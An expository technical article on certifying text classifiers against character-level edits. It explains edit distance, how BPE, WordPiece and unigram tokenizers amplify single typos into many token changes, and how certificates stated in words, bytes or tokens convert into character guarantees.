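# Certifying character-level robustness through subword tokenizers

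## Character edits, subword tokenizers and robustness certificates

A text classifier assigns each text one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". A robustness certificate is a guarantee that the label stays the same for every text in a stated set around a given text. The set usually contains every text someone could make from the original with a few small edits.

Interest in these guarantees grew out of attacks. An adversarial edit is a change meant to make the classifier err without changing how a human reads the text. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, describe how later attacks routinely break published defences, and how training on one kind of attack protects less well against other kinds. A certificate, by contrast, holds for every edit in the set, including edits that no known attack would find.

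Most current language models take subword tokens as input, not characters. A subword tokenizer first splits the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and changing one character can replace one piece with several different ones. A robustness guarantee for character edits therefore has to account for how those edits change the tokens.

### Edit distance, edit balls and certificates

A character edit inserts, deletes or substitutes one character. The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, between two texts is the smallest number of character edits that turn one into the other. *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) uses the standard recursive definition. If one text is empty, the distance is the length of the other. If both texts start with the same character, the distance is the same as the distance between the texts without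 that character. Otherwise, it is 1 plus the smallest distance that remains after dropping the first character of the original (a deletion), of the edited text (an insertion) or of both (a substitution). The distance from "lower" to "loer" is 1, since deleting the w is enough.

The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that this distance is a metric, so it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. *AdaptDel* (2025) notes that the symmetry fails when deletions are allowed but insertions are not, or the reverse. For example, one deletion turns "lower" into "loer", but no sequence of deletions turns "loer" back into "lower".

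The edit ball of radius r around a text x, written B_r(x), is the set of all texts within edit distance r of x. Its size grows exponentially with r and is large even when r is small. With an alphabet of 26 letters, the ball of radius 1 around "lower" contains 282 strings: the word itself, 5 deletions, 125 substitutions and 151 distinct insertions. Abad Rocamora and colleagues counted up to 33,742 texts within one character edit of a single sentence in SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, and up to 85,686 for an item in the news dataset AG-News.

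A certificate of radius r at x is then the statement

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B_r(x),

where f(x) is the label that the classifier f gives to x. The certified radius at x is the largest r for which the certificate holds. Each certificate belongs to one text, so a spam filter can have a certified radius of 3 at one message and 0 at the next. The unit matters too. In their experiments Huang and colleagues count edits of whole words, and a radius of 3 words is a different guarantee from a radius of 3 characters.

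A prediction can meet this definition even if its label is wrong. For example, a filter that marks every message as spam has a valid certificate of any radius at every message. Some works also require the label to be correct. Abad Rocamora and colleagues require the true label to score higher than every other label throughout the ball, so the condition fails if the classifier mislabels x itself.

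### What a certifying method can get wrong

A certifying method takes a classifier, a text and a radius, and returns "certified" or "not certified". The method is sound if it returns "certified" only when the classifier gives every text in the ball the same label. It is complete if it certifies every text whose label holds throughout the ball, so that "not certified" proves that a label-changing edit exists. With an incomplete method, "not certified" may mean only that the method's bounds were too loose.

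Most practical methods give up completeness. In *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, Li, Xie and Li (2020) explain that complete verification of neural networks is NP-complete and does not scale to networks of common size, while faster methods compute a conservative bound that is often far from the true value. They mainly consider images, where the set around an input is continuous and infinite. Text is discrete, as Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) stress in *NLP Verification*, and an edit ball over a finite alphabet is finite. Running the classifier on every text in the ball is therefore sound and complete, but it is slow, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues did so only at distance 1.

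A deterministic method is always sound. A probabilistic method draws random samples and has a small chance, at most α, of issuing a wrong certificate. Casadio and colleagues do not count such methods as strictly sound. Huang and colleagues, for example, estimate each certified radius from 4,000 random samples at a confidence level of 95%. This means that the sampling procedure produces a wrong certificate for a given text in at most 5% of its runs. A correct certificate covers every text in the ball, not just 95% of them.

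### From characters to token numbers

Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* page, which documents a widely used open-source library, lists four stages between raw text and the network's input: normalizer, pre-tokenizer, subword algorithm and post-processor. Each stage can change how a character edit affects that input.

The normalizer rewrites the raw string. It may lowercase letters, strip accents, or unify different Unicode encodings of the same character. This removes some edits before they can affect later steps, such as replacing e with é when the normalizer strips accents.

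The pre-tokenizer splits the normalized string at spaces, punctuation or digits, depending on its settings. With one setting in Hugging Face's *Components* documentation, "Hello there!" becomes `Hello`, `there` and `!`; with another, the exclamation mark stays attached to `there`. The subword algorithm then works inside each piece, so no token crosses a split. This matters a good deal for certificates, because an edit inside one piece leaves the tokens in the others unchanged unless it also changes the splits. Inserting a comma can add a split, and deleting a space can remove one. Some newer tokenizers deliberately let tokens cross splits. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) compares ordinary byte-pair encoding with SuperBPE, which merges across splits once its vocabulary has passed a set size.

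Next, the subword algorithm splits each piece into tokens and replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Many tokenizers start from bytes instead of characters, which reduces the starting alphabet from more than 130,000 Unicode characters to 256 values and lets them encode any input. But a character outside the basic Latin set takes two to four bytes, so a single character edit can change several bytes.

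The post-processor adds special tokens, such as markers for the beginning and end of the text. The library can also truncate inputs to a maximum number of tokens. If a text is near that limit, an edit in the first line that raises the token count can make the library drop tokens from the end.

The network receives only the list of numbers. It looks up a vector for each number, the embedding of the corresponding token. Its layers turn the sequence of embeddings into one score per label, and the network predicts the label with the highest score. In a character-level certificate, f stands for the whole process from the raw string to the label.

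### Byte-pair encoding

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) began as a data compression technique. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it so that translation systems could handle words missing from their vocabulary. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (Jiang and Gong, 2026) describes it as the de facto standard for large language models and gives GPT-5 and Qwen-3 as examples.

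To build the tokenizer, a program first splits a training corpus into single characters. It then repeatedly counts all adjacent pairs of symbols and merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever it occurs. Each round adds one merge rule to a ranked list and one token to the vocabulary. The number of rounds is the only setting to choose.

Tokenizing a new text involves no counting. Berglund and van der Merwe (2023), in *Formalizing BPE Tokenization*, set out the procedure:

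1. Split the text into single symbols.
2. Among the rules whose pair occurs somewhere in the sequence, pick the highest-ranked one.
3. Join that pair at its leftmost occurrence.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no rule applies.

A dictionary of four rules, modelled on an example by Sennrich and colleagues, is small enough to work by hand. In order of rank, the rules of this toy dictionary are

1. l + o → lo
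2. lo + w → low
3. e + r → er
4. low + er → lower

and its vocabulary consists of the 26 letters plus `lo`, `low`, `er` and `lower`. The string "lower" starts as l, o, w, e, r. Rule 1 gives lo, w, e, r. Rule 2 gives low, e, r. Rule 3 gives low, er, and rule 4 joins those two into the single token `lower`. Three strings at edit distance 1 come out quite differently:

| String | Character edit | Rules that apply | Tokens | Token edit distance from `lower` |
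|---|---|---|---|---|
| lower | none | 1, 2, 3, 4 | lower | 0 |
| loer | delete w | 1, 3 | lo, er | 2 |
| lowzer | insert z after w | 1, 2, 3 | low, z, er | 3 |
| lzower | insert z after l | 3 | l, z, o, w, er | 5 |

The token edit distance counts insertions, deletions and substitutions of whole tokens. It is largest for "lzower" because the z separates l from o, which disables three of the four rules. Rule 1 has no pair to join, rule 2 needs the `lo` that rule 1 would have made, and rule 4 needs the `low` that rule 2 would have made.

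SentencePiece, Google's tokenizer library, picks the highest-ranked applicable rule at every step, while Hugging Face's implementation keeps applying the rule it has picked until that rule's pair is gone. Berglund and van der Merwe give an example with two rules, ab + a ranked above a + b, in which the SentencePiece procedure splits "abababa" into aba, b, aba and the Hugging Face procedure splits it into ab, ab, aba. They prove that the two procedures always agree if the dictionary is proper, meaning that every multi-character part of a rule is the product of some higher-ranked rule. Dictionaries learned from a corpus by counting are proper, and so is the toy dictionary. If the rules were edited by hand, a certificate computed with one library may not hold for a classifier that runs on the other.

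The tokenizer's output is only one of several ways to spell a string with the vocabulary. In the toy vocabulary, seven token sequences spell "lower", from l, o, w, e, r up to the single token. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the sequence that the tokenizer returns the canonical tokenization and all others non-canonical. All seven sequences decode to "lower", but the tokenizer always encodes "lower" as the canonical one. Someone who can edit only characters cannot choose among them, so a character-level certificate has to cover only the canonical tokenization of each edited text.

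### WordPiece and unigram tokenizers

WordPiece, the algorithm in Google's 2018 language model BERT, uses no merge rules when it tokenizes. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a longest match from the left. The algorithm takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, cuts it off, and repeats on the remainder. Tokens that continue a word carry the prefix ##. If nothing matches at some step, the entire word becomes a single unknown-word token. The paper's example vocabulary contains a, abcdx, ##b, ##c, ##cdy and ##dz. "abcdx" is then one token, while "abcdz" becomes a, ##b, ##c, ##dz. The string "abcd" becomes the unknown-word token, because no entry can cover the final d. Substituting the last letter of "abcdx" can therefore turn one token into four, and deleting it loses the word's spelling entirely. On the toy vocabulary,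 longest match produces the same tokens as BPE for all four strings in the table, apart from the ## marks.

*Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018) introduced the unigram tokenizer, which Google's language model T5 uses. The tokenizer stores a probability for every token and treats tokens as independent, so the probability of a segmentation is the product of its tokens' probabilities. It outputs the most probable segmentation, which the Viterbi algorithm finds without listing all the candidates, by moving through the text and keeping the best segmentation up to each position. Suppose that `lower` has probability 0.001, `low` 0.02 and `er` 0.03. The pair `low`, `er` has probability 0.0006, so the tokenizer outputs `lower`. If `lower` had probability 0.0005, it would output the pair instead. Unigram tokenizers are less common in practice, which *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization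 for Language Model Training* (2026) attributes to a more resource-intensive and difficult implementation.

### Why the tokenizer is hard to verify

Tools that verify neural networks mostly work by bounding how far the output can move when the input moves a little. They can't do this for a tokenizer, because it is a discrete function with no gradient. The smallest possible change to a string is one whole character, and changing "lower" to "lzower" takes the output from one token to five with no intermediate values. The effect isn't limited to toy examples. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) found that, for five tokenizers, character noise disturbed the token sequence six to ten times as much as word noise.

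Changes in input length are a separate problem. Most successful certification methods for text use interval bound propagation, which sets a lower and an upper limit on every input coordinate and computes the limits on each layer's output from those of the previous layer. It requires an input of fixed length, which is why, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain, earlier methods of this kind handled only replacements and not insertions or deletions. If a replacement may put any character at any position, the intervals have to be wide enough for every character everywhere, and the resulting box contains all texts of that length. A replacement may also change the length of the input once a subword tokenizer is involved. For example, "lozer" differs from "lower" by one substituted letter and has three tokens, lo, z and er.

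Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead certify robustness using Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that the distance between two outputs is never more than L times the distance between the two inputs. Let g(x) be the margin at x, the predicted label's score minus the runner-up's, and suppose each edit changes the margin by at most G. After k edits the margin is at least g(x) − kG, so the predicted label cannot change if k is below g(x)/G. For example, if the margin is 2.5 and G = 1, the prediction is certified against up to two edits.

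This is attractive because the product of the constants of functions applied one after another is a valid bound for the whole chain. A bound for the tokenizer, in token edits per character edit, could be multiplied by a bound for the network, in score change per token edit. The table shows that the toy tokenizer's constant is at least 5. A network with a margin of 2.5 and a constant of 1 per token edit would then have a certified radius of two token edits but, by this argument, zero character edits. A usable certificate needs either a small constant for the tokenizer or a better argument than multiplying the constants.

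Abad Rocamora and colleagues' certification method, LipsLev, has so far been used on classifiers that give each character its own embedding and have no subword tokenizer. *Lipschitz Thinking*, an October 2026 tutorial, still describes this work as a first step for text. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list tokenizers first among the obstacles to extending the method to Transformers, the network design behind current language models. Because tokenizers such as SentencePiece group neighbouring characters before the network receives them, they write, "methods for computing the Lipschitz constant of tokenizers are needed". For a character-level certificate, that means finding a finite bound, if one exists, on how many token edits a single character edit can cause in any text.

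## Deciding which edits the certificate counts

The claim "robust to 4 edits" is ambiguous unless it defines an edit. Inserting a z into "lower" is one edit if the unit is the character or the word, but it can be five token edits under the toy tokenizer. The definition also affects how useful the certificate is, because a narrow claim is easier to certify than a broad one.

### The adversary's unit

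CERT-ED, the 2024 method of Huang and colleagues, keeps the unit of editing separate from the model. One parameter, t, is the adversary's tokenizer. It cuts a text into the pieces that an adversary can insert, delete or substitute. A second parameter, o, lists which of those three operations the adversary may use. The distance dist_{o,t}(x̄, x) is the smallest number of allowed operations on these pieces that turns x̄ into x, and the certificate covers the set

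B_r(x; o, t) = { x̄ : dist_{o,t}(x̄, x) ≤ r }.

This definition does not use the classifier's tokenizer. If t splits at whitespace, "the lower bound" has three pieces, regardless of how many subword tokens the model splits them into. If t splits text into characters, the set is the edit ball that a character-level certificate needs.

CERT-ED uses a deletion technique that was first applied to bytes. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) certifies a malware detector that reads executable files as byte sequences, and notes that the same method works on larger chunks, such as whole machine instructions. CERT-ED accepts any t, but its experiments use whitespace-separated words to allow comparison with earlier word-level attacks and defences. Getting a character radius from those results requires a conversion.

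### From words to characters

Take a word to be any unbroken run of characters other than spaces, so that "there!" is one word. The cost of a single character edit then depends on whether it affects a space:

| Character edit in "the lower bound" | Result | Word edits |
|---|---|---|
| substitute a letter | the lozer bound | 1 (substitution) |
| insert a space inside a word | the low er bound | 2 (substitution and insertion) |
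| replace an inner letter with a space | the lo er bound | 2 (substitution and insertion) |
| delete a space | thelower bound | 2 (substitution and deletion) |
| replace a space with a letter | thexlower bound | 2 (substitution and deletion) |

Each character edit amounts to at most two word edits, so by the triangle inequality, k character edits amount to at most 2k word edits. A word radius of r therefore guarantees robustness to r character edits if the adversary cannot make edits that affect spaces, and to r/2 rounded down otherwise. More generally, s edits that affect spaces and c edits that don't are safe whenever 2s + c ≤ r. For example, r = 4 allows one deleted space plus two typos within words.

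Anyone who can type a letter can usually type a space, so r/2 is the sensible default. The larger figure is justified only when something prevents people from adding spaces, such as a form with a separate field for each word.

Doubling an existing space leaves the list of words unchanged, so it counts as zero word edits. A classifier that receives the original spacing could still change its label. In the experiments of *AdaptDel*, the program splits the text at whitespace, deletes words, and joins the rest into a string for the model's own tokenizer. If it joins them with single spaces, the doubled space is gone before the model runs.

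In the main CERT-ED results, the median certified radius is 2 words on AG-News and IMDB film reviews, 6 words on SpamAssassin e-mails and LUN news articles, and 8 words on SatNews, a set of satirical and real news. If spaces can be edited, these radii become 1, 3 and 4 characters, respectively.

This conversion loses much of the guarantee. On AG-News, the median certificate covers at least 10^12.65 texts, a few trillion, if the adversary picks words from a vocabulary of 50,265. Only tens of thousands of texts are within one character edit of an input in the same dataset. The rest of the word certificate covers whole-word replacements, which someone worried about typos may not need. Counting word edits also has a benefit, because any number of character edits inside one word counts as a single word edit. For example, typing "teh" for "the" takes two character edits but only one word edit.

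Once converted to character edits, CERT-ED's results can be compared with those of LipsLev, the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, which counts characters from the start. LipsLev certifies and correctly labels 38.80% of AG-News texts at one character edit and 13.93% at two. CERT-ED's median of 2 words means that it certifies at least half of its AG-News texts against one character edit. Since 93.33% of its labels are correct, at least 43% of the texts are both certified and correctly labelled. But CERT-ED's certificates hold with 95% confidence and need thousands of model runs per text, while LipsLev is deterministic and needs one.

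### Certificates that only cover substitutions

Many word certificates use Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. Such a certificate, whatever its radius, covers no edit that changes the number of words. Huang and colleagues give an example in which an attack called Clare inserts two words into a spam message. Their certificate has a radius of 3 and covers the edited message.

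A single character edit can also change the number of words. Inserting a space in "lower" splits it into two words, and an adversary who leaves the spaces alone can still delete the word "a" with one keystroke. RanMASK, the baseline in the CERT-ED experiments, certifies only word substitutions. Its median radius equals CERT-ED's on four of the five datasets, but its certified radius against arbitrary character edits is zero.

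If the adversary deletes one space and inserts another further on, the number of words stays the same, but every word in between moves by one position. Hamming distance counts nearly all of those words as changed, whereas edit distance counts at most four word edits.

A certificate's coverage also depends on which words may replace the original. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certifies against synonym substitutions, so it covers "lozer" only if "lozer" is on the synonym list for "lower". *RobustMask* (2025), which certifies the ranking of search results, allows any substitute word, as does CERT-ED. CERT-ED uses its vocabulary size of 50,265 only to estimate how many texts a certificate covers, and it has no effect on the radius. Converting a guarantee about words into one about characters requires allowing any substitute word, because most typos produce strings that are in no dictionary.

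### From bytes to characters

A character takes one to four bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding for text. Inserting or deleting a four-byte character requires four byte edits, and replacing one character with another requires at most as many byte edits as there are bytes in the longer character. A byte radius of r therefore guarantees robustness to r/4 character edits, rounded down. If the text and all edits use only unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation, every character is one byte and the guarantee covers r character edits. For Greek or Cyrillic letters, which take two bytes each, it covers r/2, rounded down.

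Huang and colleagues report that the malware detector classified 91% of files both correctly and with a certified radius of at least 128 bytes. On text, that radius would cover 32 arbitrary characters, but executables are much longer than most messages, so a radius that large is unlikely for an e-mail.

"Character" has to mean a Unicode code point here, not whatever a reader sees as one symbol. A flag emoji consists of two code points of four bytes each, so typing one flag counts as two character edits and eight byte edits.

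### From the model's own tokens to characters

A certificate can count edits in the model's own tokens, which are what the network receives, but a radius in these tokens does not by itself give a character radius. In the toy tokenizer, "lzower" is one character edit but five token edits from "lower", so a certificate for four token edits does not guarantee robustness to even one character edit.

The missing quantity is the amplification constant A, the largest token edit distance that one character edit can cause. If A is finite and known, a token radius r guarantees robustness to r/A character edits, rounded down. Without A or an upper bound on it, the certificate can still be valid for token edits, but the number of arbitrary typos it covers is unknown.

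The word "token" is ambiguous because in CERT-ED it can mean a word or a subword. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) builds on CERT-ED for an AG-News classifier and describes the threat as edit distance "at the token level". If a token is a whitespace-separated word, as in the CERT-ED experiments, a radius of 4 under all three operations converts to 2 characters. If it is one of the model's subwords, the radius can't be converted to characters until A is known.

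### Which operations to allow

Giving the adversary fewer operations makes CERT-ED's certificate larger only if substitutions are excluded, because the formula for the radius is the same for every set of operations that includes them. Suppose the method deletes 90% of the words at random in each copy it classifies, and the top label scores 0.95 and the runner-up 0.05. The published formulas then give a radius of 5 with substitutions allowed, whether or not the adversary may also insert and delete. Without substitutions the radius is 6, and for insertions alone it is 21.

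A list of edit operations is meaningful only if it specifies the unit being edited. A certificate for 21 inserted words doesn't carry over to characters. Inserting a letter into a word substitutes that word, so the certificate covers no typo inside an existing word.

Restricting the operations also makes it matter which message the certificate starts from. A spam filter receives only the edited message, but the certificate has to certify the label of the original. If the adversary can only insert characters, the possible originals are the messages reachable from the received one by deletions. Zargarbashi and colleagues call this set the inverse ball. Certifying the received message against further insertions would therefore cover the wrong set. When all three operations are allowed, the distance is symmetric and the two sets are the same.

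A certificate should also cover mixtures of operations. Text-CRS, a 2024 method, certifies limited word substitutions, insertions and deletions, each as a separate type of attack. Huang and colleagues found that this gives an edit-distance radius of zero for any text longer than two words.

### Which characters to allow

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) certifies against synonym replacements and, separately, against character edits. The only character edits it allows are typos that replace a character with one nearby on the keyboard. It counts 2,951 possible variants of the sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." with up to 3 typos. That is the total if each of the sentence's 26 letters has a single permitted replacement, since there are 26 ways to choose one letter, 325 to choose two and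 2,600 to choose three.

If any of the other 25 letters could replace each letter, the same sentence would have 40,828,775 variants, even without insertions or deletions. The narrow set is a reasonable model of accidental typos, although it leaves out doubled and missing letters. It is a poor model of someone trying to get past a filter, who can choose any character.

A certificate that allows edits to use "any character" still needs a stated alphabet. Abad Rocamora and colleagues define their distance over texts from a fixed alphabet, so a certificate based on it covers an edited text only if all its characters are in that alphabet. If the alphabet is lower-case English, the certificate doesn't cover a text containing a Cyrillic а, even though it looks just like the Latin a. The deployed system has to reject such characters or map them into the alphabet before classifying.

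### Normalized text and token input

Which edits the certificate must count depends on whether the adversary changes the text before or after normalization. If a system strips accents, normalization undoes a change from e to é in the raw text, so the certificate covers that edit automatically. If the adversary can edit the text after normalization, for instance because a separate service normalizes it earlier, the é reaches the model.

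Normalization can also multiply edits. Unicode has a single character, U+FDFA, for an Arabic phrase of four words. The common normalization form NFKC expands it to 18 characters, three of them spaces, so an adversary who inserts this one character into the raw text makes 18 character edits in the normalized text. A radius computed on normalized text must therefore be divided by the largest expansion the normalizer allows, unless the system rejects characters that expand. If the text is split into words after normalization, the limit of two word edits per character edit also fails, because one inserted character can add several words.

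Some systems accept token IDs instead of text. An adversary with this access can choose a non-canonical tokenization, such as l, o, w, e, r for "lower". The character edit distance is then zero, but a character-level certificate covers only canonical tokenizations, so it gives no protection at any radius. The system can restore the protection by decoding the IDs to text and tokenizing that text again.

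### One claim in different units

A complete claim specifies all of these choices, as in "The label stays the same after at most 2 insertions, deletions or substitutions of Unicode code points, spaces included, anywhere in the raw text, for an adversary who submits text." The table shows how many arbitrary character edits the shorter claim "robust to 4 edits" guarantees robustness against. The numbers hold if the adversary submits text and normalization does not turn one edit into several. "Spaces fixed" means that no edit adds, removes or replaces a space.

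| What "4 edits" counts | Characters, spaces fixed | Characters, spaces editable |
|---|---|---|
| Characters, all three operations | 4 | 4 |
| Characters, keyboard-neighbour substitutions only | 0 (4 typos of this kind) | 0 (4 typos of this kind) |
| UTF-8 bytes, all three operations | 1 (4 if every character is one byte) | 1 (4 if every character is one byte) |
| Whitespace-separated words, all three operations, any replacement | 4 | 2 |
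| Whitespace-separated words, substitutions only, any replacement | 4, if no word appears or vanishes | 0 |
| Whitespace-separated words, synonym substitutions only | 0 | 0 |
| Whitespace-separated words, insertions only | 0 | 0 |
| The model's own tokens, amplification constant A | 4/A, rounded down | 4/A, rounded down |
| The model's own tokens, A unknown | no guarantee | no guarantee |

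## What one character edit does to the token sequence

A verifier that works on tokens has to cover every token sequence that the tokenizer returns for some text in the edit ball. This set, the tokenized edit ball, is usually the same size as the ball of texts but much harder to describe.

### The number of sequences

A tokenizer is lossless if decoding its output always gives back the original text. A lossless tokenizer never gives two different texts the same token sequence, because the decoder could return only one of them. *The Foundations of Tokenization* (Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues, 2024) treats a tokenizer as a pair of maps, an encoder from text to tokens and a decoder from tokens to text, and calls the encoder injective if different texts always get different token sequences.

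The number of token sequences therefore equals the number of texts. By the formulas in *Minimum size of insertion/deletion/substitution balls* (Pi and Zhang, 2025), a word of n letters over an alphabet of q letters has n(q − 1) neighbours by substitution and (n + 1)(q − 1) + 1 by insertion. The number of neighbours by deletion depends on the word, as *On the Size of Balls and Anticodes of Small Diameter* (2022) points out. For single deletions, it equals the number of runs (unbroken blocks of one letter), so "lower" has five and "hello" has four. Over 26 letters, "lower" has 281 neighbours, as counted earlier, and the toy BPE dictionary gives each a different token sequence. A 200-character message has almost 38,000 neighbours if edits can use the 95 printable ASCII characters.

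Lossy steps shrink the set of sequences to check. If the alphabet also includes capitals, "lower" has 567 neighbours, but lowercasing leaves only 282 different strings. These are the 281 lowercase neighbours and "lower" itself, which "Lower" and "lOwer" both become. An unknown-word token can shrink the set much further. With the small WordPiece vocabulary from earlier (a, abcdx, ##b, ##c, ##cdy, ##dz), only 4 of the 281 neighbours of "abcdx" can be split into known pieces. The other 277 all become the unknown-word token, so a verifier has only 5 sequences to check, but the classifier cannot tell those 277 words apart.

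*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) shows that multilingual BERT's tokenizer turns the correctly spelled Turkish word "ineğin" ("the cow's") into the unknown-word token, but splits the misspelling "inekin", which differs by one letter, into `in` and `##ekin`. In the same paper, language models' average accuracy loss on text with styled Unicode letters was 53%. The loss was 11% for the model with the XGLM tokenizer, whose NFKC normalization turns many styled letters back into plain ones.

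### The shape of the set

The 281 neighbours of "lower" are all within one character edit of a word that is a single token, and none of them is a single token itself:

| Tokens | Neighbours | Example | Token edit distance from `lower` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 | lowers: lower, s | 1 (52 strings) or 2 (3 strings) |
| 3 | 103 | lozer: lo, z, er | 3 |
| 4 | 99 | zower: z, o, w, er | 4 |
| 5 | 24 | lzower: l, z, o, w, er | 5 |

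Only the 52 strings that add a letter at the beginning or end keep the token `lower`. For the other 229, the network instead receives the embeddings of `lo`, `er` or single letters, which need not resemble the embedding of `lower`. In a character-level classifier, by contrast, "lozer" differs from "lower" in one embedding out of five.

An edit can also shift later tokens. In "lzower bound", every token of "bound" is four places further along than in "lower bound". Edit distance doesn't count this shift, since the tokens are the same. But many Transformers combine each token's embedding with its position, so the network's input changes at every later position.

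Finally, the tokens at different positions depend on each other. A neighbour's second token can be `lower` only if the first is a single letter and there is no third token. Because of this dependence, the simplest way of describing the set to a verifier does not work.

### Listing the allowed tokens position by position

When character edits keep the input the same length, a verifier can describe the possible inputs by listing the characters allowed at each position. Huang and colleagues' 2019 method for keyboard typos starts from such a description. It bounds the classifier's output over all permitted variants of a sentence, using as much computation as two runs of the network.

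With subword tokens the lists don't even have a fixed length. One remedy is to fill up short sequences with an empty symbol until all have five places. For "lower" and its 281 neighbours the lists are then:

| Position | Allowed tokens | Options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | any letter, lo, low, lower | 29 |
| 2 | any letter, er, lower, empty | 29 |
| 3 | any letter, er, empty | 28 |
| 4 | w, r, er, empty | 4 |
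| 5 | er, empty | 2 |

These lists allow 154,309 sequences even if empty symbols may appear only at the end, but the verifier needs to cover only 282. One of the allowed sequences is `lower`, `lower`, `er`, `er`, `er`, which spells a 16-letter string at edit distance 11 from "lower". If the classifier changes its label on that string, the verifier returns "not certified", even though one edit could not produce the string. Making separate lists for each sequence length reduces the total to 38,589, which is still about 137 times the number needed.

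The lists also allow `l`, `o`, `w`, `er`, which spells "lower", but the tokenizer never returns this sequence because it always merges the first three letters. Such non-canonical sequences are very common. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) counts hundreds of encodings for the string "Hello, world", only one of them canonical, and *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes that the number of encodings grows exponentially with the length of the text.

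Most of what the lists leave out is information about neighbouring tokens. *The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding* (Nidhögg, 2026) proves that, for every BPE dictionary, a token sequence is canonical exactly when every adjacent pair in it is canonical. An automaton can enforce this rule while counting character edits, which a separate list for each position cannot do.

### How many tokens a typo changes on average

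Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured the effect on real tokenizers. They replaced each character with a random one with a fixed probability, or deleted each word with the same probability, and computed the token edit distance from the clean text. At a rate of 10%, the distances per token of clean text were:

| Tokenizer | Words deleted | Characters replaced | Ratio |
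|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece (MiniLM, BGE) | 0.09 | 0.72 | 7.8 |
| SentencePiece (GTR-T5) | 0.09 | 0.86 | 9.8 |
| BPE (GPT-2) | 0.11 | 0.71 | 6.8 |
| BPE (Qwen2.5) | 0.11 | 0.66 | 6.2 |
| BPE (Llama) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 6.6 |

The ratios compare equal rates, not equal numbers of edits. In a text of 20 five-letter words, a 10% rate replaces about ten letters but deletes only two words. Per edit, one character substitution changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and one word deletion changed 1.0 to 1.7, so there is still a gap, but it is much smaller than it appears in the table. The range for substitutions is an estimate of average amplification. With the toy dictionary, the 125 substitutions in "lower" change 3.4 tokens on average, which happens to fall within that range.

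Several edits close together change the token sequence less than the same number spread out. Tao and colleagues corrupted text in blocks while holding the total share of corrupted characters fixed. Going from single characters to blocks of 12 cut the token edit distance from 0.73 to 0.36 per token. Once a typo has split a word into fragments, a second typo in the same word changes fewer additional tokens. Someone attacking a classifier would therefore do better to spread the edits over several words.

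Altıntaş and colleagues show how tokenizers differ on a single typo, "doctro" for "doctor". The typo swaps two letters, so it counts as two character edits.

| Tokenizer | doctor | doctro | Token edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GPT-4o, Tekken, Aya | doctor | doct, ro | 2 |
| Multilingual BERT | doctor | doc, ##tro | 2 |
| Comma | do, ctor | doc, tro | 2 |
| Llama-3.2 | doctor | do, ct, ro | 3 |
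| ByT5 (bytes) | d, o, c, t, o, r | d, o, c, t, r, o | 2 |

ByT5's byte tokenizer has the same token edit distance as GPT-2's tokenizer, but it keeps the first four tokens in place, while GPT-2's keeps none of the original word's tokens. Token edit distance doesn't capture this difference, which may matter more for a network than the number of token edits.

Overlap measures can detect changes in the token sequence. In *SuTRA*, Rathore, Gole and colleagues (2026) altered 10,000 words each in Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati with typos and changed word endings. They then computed the Jaccard overlap between the segmentations of the original and altered words, which is the number of distinct tokens that occur in both divided by the number that occur in either. Ordinary BPE had an overlap of 0.31 to 0.39, depending on the language, and WordPiece and unigram tokenizers scored about as low. SuTRA, a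 BPE variant that avoids merges across the boundaries between roots and affixes, reached 0.79 to 0.89.

A high overlap can mean that the tokens are small. A tokenizer that splits everything into letters has an overlap of 5/6 between "lower" and "lzower", while the toy dictionary has an overlap of zero. Small tokens probably explain part of the high overlap of two other tokenizers in the comparison, SuperBPE (0.62 to 0.66) and MorphTok (0.79 to 0.82). They used 2.5 to 3.5 tokens per morpheme, the smallest meaningful part of a word. SuTRA used only 1.4 to 1.8, so small tokens are a less likely explanation for its overlap. Overlap also ignores order and repetition. A sequence can have an overlap of 1 with the original and still be many token edits away, so none of these figures can be converted into an amplification constant.

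### What the changed tokens do to predictions

Tao and colleagues also measured how quickly models get worse as noise increases. They started with nine models that turn sentences into vectors, and scored each by how well the similarity of two vectors matched human ratings of the sentences. If ε is the noise rate, the share of the clean score that remained closely followed

score(ε) / score(0) = A·e^(−kε) + (1 − A),

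where A, which is not the amplification constant here, was close to 1 for all nine models. The decay rate k was 1.41 to 1.57 for deleted words and 5.68 to 8.70 for replaced characters. With 10% of the words deleted, the models kept 87% to 89% of their score. With 10% of the characters replaced they kept 51% to 63%.

The character-noise curves also differed far more between models than the word-noise curves did, with a spread of 14.2% of the mean compared with 2.2%. Among models that share the MiniLM tokenizer, the character-noise spread fell to 5.6%, which suggests that much of the difference comes from the tokenizer.

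Generative language models showed a similar pattern. Across 18 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between next-token probabilities predicted with and without 10% character noise ranged from 0.24 to 0.36. This divergence is 0 for identical predictions and at most about 0.69. The two largest models had the two highest values, so greater size alone did not make a model robust to noise.

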